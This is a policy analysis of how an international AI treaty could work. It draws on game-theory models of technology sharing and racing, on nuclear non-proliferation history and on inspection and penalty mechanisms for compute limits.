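The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's older discoveries. It cannot make much use of its secret advances without revealing them, and an accident would also expose the research. For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. For others, including when the threshold is many rounds away or accidents would be very damaging, the laggard does better to save the cost of research and rely on what the leader shares.

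In another extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so it cannot demand an older advance for each new one. The leader hands over one advance at fixed intervals instead. If the leader is unlucky and makes too few discoveries, its lead may disappear, leaving it with nothing to share. The laggard cannot tell this from a broken promise, so the bargain collapses. The bargain can still be worth making if advances are neither too rare nor too frequent, their value is in a middle range, and each has only a small chance of crossing the threshold.

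These results suggest that a treaty with shared technology might need less inspection than one without it, because the laggard has a continuing benefit to lose and small violations may not matter much. But in each extension, only one side lacks information about the other. If the laggard could research secretly while the leader hid its discoveries, both would have reason to doubt the exchange. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

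### How well does the model fit AI?

The model has two players, but a real agreement between the United States and China would leave out other countries, and any of them could keep racing or get the shared knowledge from the laggard. Many of the discoveries also belong to companies. In the model, a company's research can count as its government's only if the government controls who gets access to it, so the US government would have to be able to make American companies hand over valuable techniques to a Chinese rival.

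It also assumes that the laggard learns only from its own research and from what the leader chooses to share. In Gan's model of a pause, the laggard closes about a tenth of the gap every month by picking up the leader's work without any agreement. This accounts for 81 per cent of its progress at first. Gan derived this figure from assumptions about how quickly the laggard could catch up, not from measurements. But if much of the leader's knowledge leaks anyway, an offer to share it is worth less, and the leader cannot hold the gap steady by choosing what to share.

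Both states also need to agree on how large the gap is, which is difficult when the best models are unreleased. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two AI companies that can either race or keep pace with safety research. Each sees the other's new models only when they are deployed, some time after they are built. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival reacts. If the risk is low, the companies race even when the delay is short. If it is moderate, they can keep holding back only if the delay is short enough. If it is high enough, they can hold back however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

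Stafford and Trager assume that shared knowledge is safe, which is doubtful for AI. The leader may have found the accidents that a technique causes in its own use, but the laggard could use the same technique harmfully. Sharing an older advance also helps the laggard reach the forbidden one, because a state that learns how to train last year's model has learned much of what it needs to train the next.

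The leader could share a finished model instead of the methods behind it. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, whichever country is behind could catch up instantly if the leader shared its best model. If both sides always did this, neither would gain from winning. Stafford and Trager's bargain, however, depends on the leader holding back the final advance. Closing the gap completely could leave the two states as close rivals, each tempted to make the next advance alone. Sharing could also lead a laggard to use a risky technology. In the model presented in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves such a technology unused unless it catches up with the leader.

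The hardest assumption to accept is that the laggard will let its rival reach transformative AI first. In the example, the laggard loses a fixed 4 a round by doing so, which it can weigh against the benefits of shared knowledge. Its government might instead expect the country to lose its independence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would ruin both sides equally, whoever caused it. Racing is then the laggard's only rational choice, because waiting would not protect it from a catastrophe caused by its rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

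Under a sharing deal, the leader also has a reason to keep its promises only until it wins, because the laggard's threat to resume racing is worthless afterwards. Stafford and Trager's model ends when the leader wins, but a real laggard would worry about what the leader did next. It might try to sabotage the leader's data centres before that point, a possibility Stafford and Trager leave for later research. The bargain therefore suits a world in which the final breakthrough is distant or its benefits are easy to divide. If both governments expected a decisive breakthrough within a year, a few of the leader's older discoveries would be poor compensation for the laggard.

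### What happens when rivals learn how far apart they are?

A treaty that made states declare their chips and training runs would also show them who was ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modelled how such knowledge affects the danger of a race without an agreement. Each of two states has some level of research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. Whatever remains is its performance, which determines its chance of winning:

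chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead in performance))

Decisiveness measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state has a 73 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 5 and a 98 per cent chance if it is 20. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it has spent on safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that ruins both states.

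More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a larger chance of winning. At the extreme, the state with the better performance always wins. If both know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is then

leader's chance of avoiding disaster = gap in capability ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how much a state minds its rival winning safely. If enmity is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 can afford to be completely safe. A leader ahead by 0.45 accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and one ahead by only 0.09 accepts 90 per cent.

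Revealing capabilities can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover that one is far ahead, but cut corners on safety when they discover that they are close. In one simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Openness might have prevented that rush. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind in space, and they sped up a satellite programme that Eisenhower had given low priority. These cases do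 not test the model, since other features of the rivalry could also explain them.

In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to finish first. If AI development follows the same course, governments would do better to start exchanging information while the route to the most powerful systems is still uncertain. Once the last steps are clear, a government that learns a rival is close behind could speed up to finish first.

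The same information could also upset a technology-sharing bargain. In Stafford and Trager's example, a leader that believed it was two advances ahead would share. If inspectors then showed that it was three ahead, it would stop sharing, and if they showed that it was only one ahead, the laggard would start racing. But without good information, neither state could tell whether a bargain was worth making. Limiting inspectors' reports to compliance would reduce the danger, and the leader could follow a practical rule that Stafford and Trager suggest, sharing everything older than an agreed date. Neither state would then need to disclose its latest work.

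Faster detection can even discourage a state from stopping first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies facing so much risk that each would stop if the other did, and neither can restart after stopping. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection, however, tempts each company to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When the companies only partly trust each other, a modest improvement in detection can therefore destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, and a larger improvement can restore it. A treaty could avoid some of this waiting by setting a single date for both sides to stop, with inspectors already in place.

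## Which concessions have brought states into treaties, and which could be offered for AI?

Civilian nuclear technology was the NPT's official reward for giving up nuclear weapons, but many states had other reasons to comply. Some relied on a superpower for their defence, others gave in to threats, and the two superpowers jointly pressed reluctant states. Negotiators of an AI treaty could copy some of these methods more easily than others.

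### Egypt and the promise of reactors

Egypt's case is close to the official bargain. Egypt reportedly asked the Soviet Union for nuclear weapons in 1965 and asked China in 1967, but both refused (Gregory 1995, *Egypt's Nuclear Program*). It signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it for 13 years. In the late 1970s the United States added conditions to its nuclear agreements that Egypt would not accept. The Federation of American Scientists says Egypt then decided to ratify solely to obtain a nuclear power programme.

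Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1981. That June it signed an agreement with the United States that provided for about 2,000 megawatts of reactors and the uranium to fuel them. An Egyptian ambassador later gave a second reason for ratifying, a 1980 United Nations resolution, supported by Israel, on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

Egypt never built the American reactors. In 1995 it had one small Soviet research reactor, from 1961, and was waiting for a larger one from Argentina. Egyptian officials blamed foreign restrictions on exports, but Gregory thinks a shortage of money, weak political support and environmental concerns mattered more. The promise of technology helped bring Egypt into the treaty, and Egypt stayed even though most of the technology did not arrive. Nobody had been willing to sell Egypt a bomb, so it had also given up less by joining than it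 might seem.

### South Korea, Taiwan and the threat to withdraw aid

South Korea joined the NPT in April 1975, a few months after President Park Chung Hee authorised work on nuclear weapons technology. It planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* (1975), written by two members of the National Security Council staff, describes a plan to stop the purchase. The United States would warn South Korea that it might lose a loan for its second American-built reactor, and offer to support its participation in a shared plant for East Asia.

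A later plan, which the National Security Archive has published, put future nuclear cooperation and $249 million of reactor credits at stake. American officials suspected that South Korea was partly bluffing and expected it to back down. They also worried that the plant would undermine American support for defending South Korea. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor, applied similar pressure. France said it would accept a cancellation if its company recovered the roughly $4 million it had spent.

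South Korea ended negotiations with France in January 1976 and suspended its weapons programme that December, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. The History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow". Lodal and Elliott had been less confident about the longer term. They expected South Korea to still have reasons to want a bomb, and it could look for another supplier or build its own plant.

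Taiwan needed more persuasion. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), inspectors found in January 1977 that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide an exit from a research reactor's fuel pond. Fuel could have been removed secretly through it. The United States demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor down, and drafted the reply it wanted from Premier Chiang Ching-kuo. Chiang accepted the main demands in April. The following year, another team found signs of a secret enrichment programme, and the pressure resumed.

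In the 1980s, Taiwan was still trying to get within a few months of a bomb, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). In January 1988 the United States smuggled out Chang Hsien-yi, a Taiwanese scientist who had been informing on the programme. After the news broke, Taiwan surrendered equipment and its heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. Taiwan had made promises within months of being threatened, but finding out whether it was keeping them took inspections and an informant over more than a decade.

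In both countries, civilian aid gave the United States leverage because it could withdraw that aid. Bell (2023) counts this kind of leverage among the main tools of American non-proliferation policy. It worked best when other suppliers cooperated, as Canada and France did over South Korea.

### Did civilian aid spread the bomb?

Aid can also help a state build the weapon it has promised not to build. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann made the best-known case for this in *Atomic Assistance* (2012), using records of civilian nuclear agreements from the decades after 1945. He found that countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced military threats. Aid gave them trained scientists and equipment, which made a bomb look cheaper and more achievable. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research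 reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Critics have replied that Fuhrmann's category is too broad. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) attributes proliferation to a much smaller set of transfers, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons. Such programmes attract outside scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Causation may also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help.

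These findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because aid can both increase a state's ability to build a weapon and give it more to lose by trying. Which effect is stronger depends on what the supplier provides and whether it can cut off the supply. South Korea needed American loans and fuel for its reactors, while a reprocessing plant would have made it more independent. The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice between aid that keeps a state dependent and aid that teaches it to do without the supplier.

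### Promises of protection

West Germany gave up the option of its own bomb while American troops and nuclear weapons defended it. Robichaud explains in Asterisk that both superpowers made such protection conditional on their allies staying non-nuclear. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), the historian Hal Brands asks how much the promise of protection kept West Germany and South Korea non-nuclear, and how much the troops stationed there did. If the troops mattered most, a written guarantee without them would be worth much less.

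Ukraine received a weaker promise. The collapse of the Soviet Union left it with a large stock of nuclear weapons, though Russia kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine gave up the weapons in return for economic aid, reactor fuel and the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders but not to defend them with troops. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Any government asked to give up a powerful technology in return for a written assurance will be aware of this precedent.

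### When the superpowers worked together

Coe and Vaynman's earlier paper, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), combines two common descriptions of the NPT, as a bargain that benefited nearly everyone and as a cartel that the superpowers forced on the rest. In this account, most states complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, provided that their neighbours complied too. A few wanted the bomb anyway, and the superpowers coerced them. Coercion takes resources, so the superpowers could sustain it only because so few states had to be coerced. Each superpower also wanted the other to help with the coercion, since it would lose influence if it punished its own allies while its rival indulged others.

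Coe and Vaynman tested this against records of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the NPT or broke its terms, and found support for it. They conclude that the treaty greatly reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. In their account, the superpowers began to cooperate after France and China acquired the bomb and became more troublesome allies.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes that explanation in Maddux's collection. Nuti thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that cooperation became urgent once each superpower could devastate the other. On this view, the NPT gave Moscow a valuable concession because Washington would keep West Germany from getting the bomb, although the treaty's text doesn't mention this.

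The United States and China could similarly work together to press any third country that tried to build a forbidden AI cluster. Each might value a treaty partly because it restrained the other's friends. But the two now compete for influence in many of the countries they would have to press, and even their nuclear cooperation is weakening, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Collusion also offers no model for restraining the two leaders, since the superpowers built thousands of bombs while policing those of other countries.

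### Buying out a capability before it exists

Because the NPT permits enrichment and reprocessing, the United States has tried to persuade individual countries to give them up. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan agreed as a condition of nuclear cooperation, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia resisted. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, argues that refusing to supply technology was becoming less effective because France, Russia and eventually China would sell reactors on easier terms, and that threatening close allies was also unattractive.

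Volpe therefore recommends that the United States offer countries political, economic and military help in exchange for giving up the capability. The offer needs to come early, because a country that has already spent heavily on enrichment, and has an industry that depends on it, will ask for far more than one that has only a plan. Volpe expects such offers to be ineffective with mature nuclear industries such as Japan's, but sees promise in Saudi Arabia and Jordan.

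For AI, this suggests making offers to countries before they build large training clusters. A Gulf state planning its first cluster might accept guaranteed access to computing elsewhere, or agree to inspections of the site from the start. China and the United States are long past the stage at which Volpe thinks buyouts work.

### What could states offer one another for AI?

The best-known proposal for an AI bargain is Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology. In it, a coalition led by the United States would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits among members, and keep the most dangerous models, and the means of building them, from non-members. Countries would join because they would gain more from membership than they would lose through regulation.

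*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines what such a coalition might share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money those systems bring in. A treaty could also include concessions that have little to do with AI.

| Offer | Who would give it | Who would gain most | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it spread the restricted capability? |
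|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped abroad | The United States and its chip-making partners | China; countries building an AI industry | Hardly, once delivered | Yes, unless inspectors monitor them |
| Chips rented over the internet | Owners of data centres | The same | Immediately | Yes, if customers can train large models |
| Use of frontier models | Leading AI companies | Countries with little AI industry | Immediately | Somewhat, through distillation |
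| Shared revenue | AI companies or their governments | Countries with little AI industry | Future payments, yes | Only if it pays for chips or researchers |
| Safety know-how | Leading companies and safety institutes | Every country that develops or uses AI | No | Sometimes |
| Security guarantees | Great powers | Chip-supplying states | Yes | No |
| A share in decisions | The treaty's founders | China; chip-supplying states | Only by changing the treaty | Little |
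| Trade or territorial terms | Any member | Usually the rival great power | Tariff cuts, yes; territory, hardly | No, unless the trade is in chips |

**Chips.** Access to chips is the closest equivalent to the NPT's offer of reactors. Dennis and colleagues describe subsidies for developers in poorer countries and a pool of computing power that several countries pay for and share, as European states do with the particle physics laboratory CERN. Renting out chips is safer for the supplier than shipping them, because the supplier can adjust or stop a cloud service and the chips stay in a building that inspectors can visit. But customers could still use rented chips for forbidden work. Ten thousand H100s, rented for 100 days, could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 35 times the limit in the MIRI agreement. A treaty would need to restrict customers to inference or small training runs and check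 that they complied.

Chips alone are of limited use to many countries. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and trained staff often leave. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

**Use of frontier models.** Offering access to finished models avoids most of these problems and gives away less, but many countries already have it. Dennis and colleagues found in January 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered their models in most of the world, though not in China or Russia. Cheaper access would still have some value, since a year of ChatGPT's standard paid subscription cost $240, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. American export financing for AI totalled nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023, which was tiny compared with the need.

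A treaty could unintentionally make this offer more attractive. If it stopped companies from publishing the weights of stronger models, countries that now download published weights would depend on whatever access the leading AI countries provided.

**Shared revenue.** Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on hospitals as easily as on computing. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary of the report, mention a global fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Shares owned by the fund would be harder to take back than a yearly grant, so recipients might trust them more. Companies and their shareholders would probably resist such a fund. A leader might also stop paying a rival that has fallen too far behind to be a threat, as happens in Stafford and Trager's model.

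**Safety know-how.** Sharing safety knowledge can also benefit the giver. The United States shares satellite tracking data with other governments, including China's, because a collision would endanger everyone's spacecraft. AI companies could similarly share defences against cyberattacks or methods for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model. The giver cannot take this knowledge back if the recipient breaks the treaty, so it is a poor means of enforcement. Sharing it may also speed up AI development, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Tools for inspecting and securing models are less risky to share than improvements in training.

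**Security guarantees** spread no technology, but the nuclear record suggests that only some states would value them. South Korea and the Netherlands already have American protection. China would not accept American protection, and would be more interested in promises of American restraint, such as not attacking its data centres or using AI to disable its nuclear deterrent. The United States could easily make such promises, but it would be hard to verify that it was keeping them.

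The treaty could offer members a share in decisions, such as seats on its council, a vote on its thresholds, or a say in how developers test the most advanced models. Votes are more reassuring than cloud access because they are harder to revoke. But the leading countries would have to give up some control, which offering money would not require, and a council where many members had vetoes might never tighten a limit.

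Governments could exchange AI restrictions for lower tariffs or for concessions in an unrelated dispute. This widens the range of possible deals, since each side can offer whatever it least minds giving up. It also ties the treaty to other disputes, so a quarrel over trade could bring it down. Territorial concessions could be worse. If the United States won China's agreement by reducing its support for Taiwan, it would alienate Taiwan's government, and Taiwan's factories are the ones inspectors most need to enter.

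### Three kinds of recipient

A rival great power has the most to give up. If China stopped developing advanced AI while the United States continued, Washington could cut off the benefits it provided in return at any time, and by then China might be too weak to respond. China would therefore want power as well as benefits, such as copies of the weights of the most advanced US systems or a veto over how the United States used them. Sharing power makes the promise more credible because the recipient can defend its interests if the giver changes its mind, but it also gives a rival the capability that the giver most wants to control.

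Stopping both countries at the same threshold would reduce this problem. Neither would depend on the other's generosity, and China would need compensation only for being locked into second place. An arrangement closer to the NPT, in which one country stayed ahead and kept advancing, would need much larger concessions.

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply chain that inspectors would have to monitor, and the United States already relies on them to enforce its export controls. A treaty that limited chip production would reduce their companies' income and perhaps their importance to larger countries. Guaranteed purchases, a vote on production limits and firmer promises of defence would address those losses, but free access to chatbots would not.

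Countries with little AI industry would give up mostly future opportunities. They could still undermine a treaty by hosting undeclared data centres or letting smugglers move chips through their ports, so the leading countries have reason to include them. Cheap access and shared revenue would suit many of them, but Dennis and colleagues warn that such deals can deepen dependence. A country that had built its public services around a foreign model would be very vulnerable if the supplier withdrew it. A supplier might also forbid its customers to develop competing models or require them to use only its cloud service.

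This creates a conflict in every offer, because the giver wants to be able to withdraw a benefit if the recipient cheats, while the recipient wants assurance that it will not lose the benefit for any other reason. The treaty could reduce this conflict by having several countries supply each benefit and letting them suspend it only after inspectors have reported a breach. Recipients could also keep enough trained staff and computing capacity at home to switch suppliers.

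### Chip controls as bargaining material

An offer can draw states into a treaty only if they cannot get the same thing without joining. Dennis and colleagues say that benefit sharing may be redundant because markets may spread AI widely anyway. A coalition that rewards its members with chips or models therefore has to withhold them from non-members. The NPT did this by barring nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards. Egypt ratified the treaty soon after the United States tightened its own export terms.

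The United States already withholds advanced chips from China. Until recently, Chinese companies could legally get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes this harder by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

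The rule could slow Chinese developers. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all remote access to the chips. Relaxing the rule would therefore be a substantial concession, and the United States could do it in stages. It might license remote use of a fixed number of chips for a year at a time, in data centres open to inspectors. In return, China might declare its own large clusters and let inspectors count the chips in them. If China broke the agreement, the United States could end the access without having to recover any hardware.

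Remote access would be a better first offer than chip exports for that reason, but it has drawbacks. It would give Chinese companies more computing power for the work the treaty was supposed to limit. China might also feel it owes nothing in return for the end of a restriction it considers illegitimate. And the offer could lose value, because tighter controls give China a stronger reason to pay for its own chip factories. The more successful those factories are, the less the United States will have to offer. The likely terms of such a deal depend on the wider bargaining between Washington and Beijing in 2026.

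### Would concessions reward threats to race?

If states receive chips or money for agreeing not to build advanced AI, others may start a programme so that they are rewarded for stopping. Volpe calls this moral hazard and considers it a high risk of buying out nuclear technology. A government can seek such a reward without wanting the weapon. American officials suspected that South Korea was partly bluffing in the 1970s, and countries without an enrichment plant can still demand larger concessions by talking about building one.

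The treaty could discourage countries from building AI programmes just to be rewarded for giving them up by offering every member the same benefits, whether or not it had a programme. The IAEA's technical help works roughly this way, since a country doesn't have to threaten to build a bomb to get it. A cutoff date would also help, because clusters built after it would earn no extra compensation. Members could pay in instalments that depended on continued inspection, so that a state could not take the reward and then resume work.

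A credible threat to develop AI is expensive to make, which also gives some protection against states using one to win concessions. A small country would have to buy thousands of chips and hire scarce researchers before anyone took its programme seriously, and it might lose access to foreign chips in the process. Threatening to host someone else's data centre would be cheaper, and the best response to that threat would be to apply the same rules to all members.

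These measures would work less well with China, whose AI industry already gives it bargaining power that negotiators cannot ignore. China is building that industry for the commercial and military benefits it expects, not to win concessions for stopping, so refusing to negotiate would not remove its reasons for racing. The NPT made a similar compromise with the five countries it recognised as nuclear-weapon states, and offered nothing comparable to countries that tested a bomb later.

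## What would follow a suspected or proven breach?

An inspector who suspects a breach needs access to prove it, and governments then have to agree on a response. The nuclear regime has often stalled at these steps. An AI treaty would have less time for them, because a large cluster can finish a forbidden training run within days.

### From an anomaly to a visit

The IAEA can request a special inspection, including at undeclared sites, if a state's declarations leave it with doubts. It has formally done so only twice. In 1992 Romania's new government asked for one to clarify what had happened under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. A year later, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the agency found errors in North Korea's first declaration, partly by using American information. The IAEA's board approved a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the case went to the UN Security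 Council.

The refusal made the IAEA reluctant to try again. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2009 that the agency should have demanded access in Syria, where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor. The agency's board had also decided that special inspections should happen "in rare occasions only", according to Harvard's Belfer Center, so any request looked like an accusation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for lessons in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. They report that countries tend not to call for challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They give no figures for this, and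 great-power backing cannot be the whole explanation, since members of the chemical convention did not challenge countries without such backing either.

In the same data, the parties to treaties between two countries inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international body provides the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. These bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other.

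Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

An automatic trigger needs a low rate of false alarms. At the rate in Kimpson's one-chip experiment, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A usable trigger would have to depend on a pattern across many chips, and the operator might first have to let inspectors repeat some of its work. The trigger also wouldn't help against a government that refuses to let inspectors in.

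*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* leaves the decision to inspect with governments but makes it easier to reach. A majority of the 15-member council could order a challenge inspection, and the country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. A day is long enough to wipe records or hide a drive, but not to empty a large data centre of its chips. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections per country each year, unless the council changes the limit.

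### When a state refuses

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

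Iran has kept inspectors out of all the bombed sites since then. In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). At that meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said inspectors had no technical reason to stay away.

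The main worry is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to for 17 months.

Iran says it will resume inspections when conditions permit, but not while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told the Security Council in October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

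A state may refuse inspection because it is hiding something or because it fears an attack, as Iraq's government did. An AI treaty could avoid arguments about motive by making refusal itself a breach, so inspectors would not have to prove what was inside a site. To make the rule fairer, members could promise not to attack any declared site that remained open to inspection.

### How quickly would inspectors have to act?

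The IAEA bases its deadlines on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its glossary gives the conversion times below. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists the corresponding target detection times, which may be longer in countries where the agency has found no sign of undeclared work.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
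|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran notes that the goal for metal is longer than the conversion time it is supposed to match. The conversion time seems realistic, since Los Alamos apparently made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Cochran argues that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. The IAEA's staff would not have time to write a report and send it through the board to the Security Council.

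For AI, the equivalent of conversion time is how long a cluster needs to finish a forbidden run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the times are:

| H100 chips in the cluster | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 14 days | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A single deadline would therefore make little sense. Inspectors might have a month to find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips before it reached 10²⁴ operations, but only hours to stop a large declared cluster. The simulated power meter described earlier caught nearly all undisguised training within five minutes, so detection at declared sites could be fast enough, but deciding how to respond would take much longer.

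*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* gives a country accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then orders an inspection, the country has another 24 hours to grant access. By then, 20,000 H100 chips could have performed 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the draft's limit. The accuser can save time by requesting an inspection immediately, but the council must still vote.

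A more promising provision requires a cluster to be switched off if inspectors cannot be sure what it is doing. If inspectors could do this as soon as they saw an anomaly, governments could argue about the evidence while the chips were off, but false alarms would be expensive for the cluster's customers. A higher training limit would make it less necessary to act so quickly, but only while models trained below that limit remained safe.

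### Could anyone recover the weights?

If inspectors arrive after a training run has finished, they can remove the chips and delete every copy of the weights they find, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists. Nuclear inspectors can use a seal to show that plutonium is still in its container, but sealing a drive would not rule out earlier copying.

Nuclear technology has some of this problem too. The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* reports Grossi's argument that bombing cannot completely eliminate Iran's programme because "you cannot unlearn what you have learned". But Iran would still need enriched uranium for every bomb, whereas a state that has a trained model's weights can copy them as often as it likes.

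A violator would need chips to run a forbidden model. Six H100s have enough memory for the 400-gigabyte model in the first section, so nobody could reliably prevent a single copy from running. Ten thousand copies would need about 60,000 chips, which inspectors would have a much better chance of finding. Removing the violator's large clusters would therefore limit uses that need many copies, such as running thousands of them for research, but it would do little if one copy were enough to cause a catastrophe.

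A state could also steal the weights of a model that another country had trained legally. The theft would involve no large training run, so checks on training would not reveal it. A treaty could require members to protect powerful models and report any theft quickly, but neither the owner nor inspectors could recover the stolen copy.

### Penalties short of force

The quickest penalty would be to withdraw rented chips and other benefits that the supplier still controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also suggests revoking digital licences that chips would need to keep working, which could stop chips already inside the violator's territory. Governments would have to accept that others could switch off computers used by their hospitals and banks, and the chips would have to withstand determined attempts to remove the licence check.

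Sanctions are slower. The Security Council imposed them on North Korea under Resolution 1718 in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test and 13 years after it refused the special inspection. North Korea tested another bomb in 2009, according to the Washington Institute. Sanctions may still have deterred other countries. The Economist argues that fear of sanctions, isolation and military strikes is a large part of what prevents a nuclear arms race. A European diplomat told the magazine that many officials drew the opposite lesson, because the rulers of Iran, Iraq and Libya, who had negotiated over their nuclear programmes, were dead, while Kim Jong Un was alive.

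A treaty can include penalties that an offender's ally cannot veto in the UN Security Council. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could complain of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not block the sanctions with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, though Russia and China rejected the result. An AI treaty could likewise stop chip deliveries once inspectors reported a breach, until the council voted to resume them.

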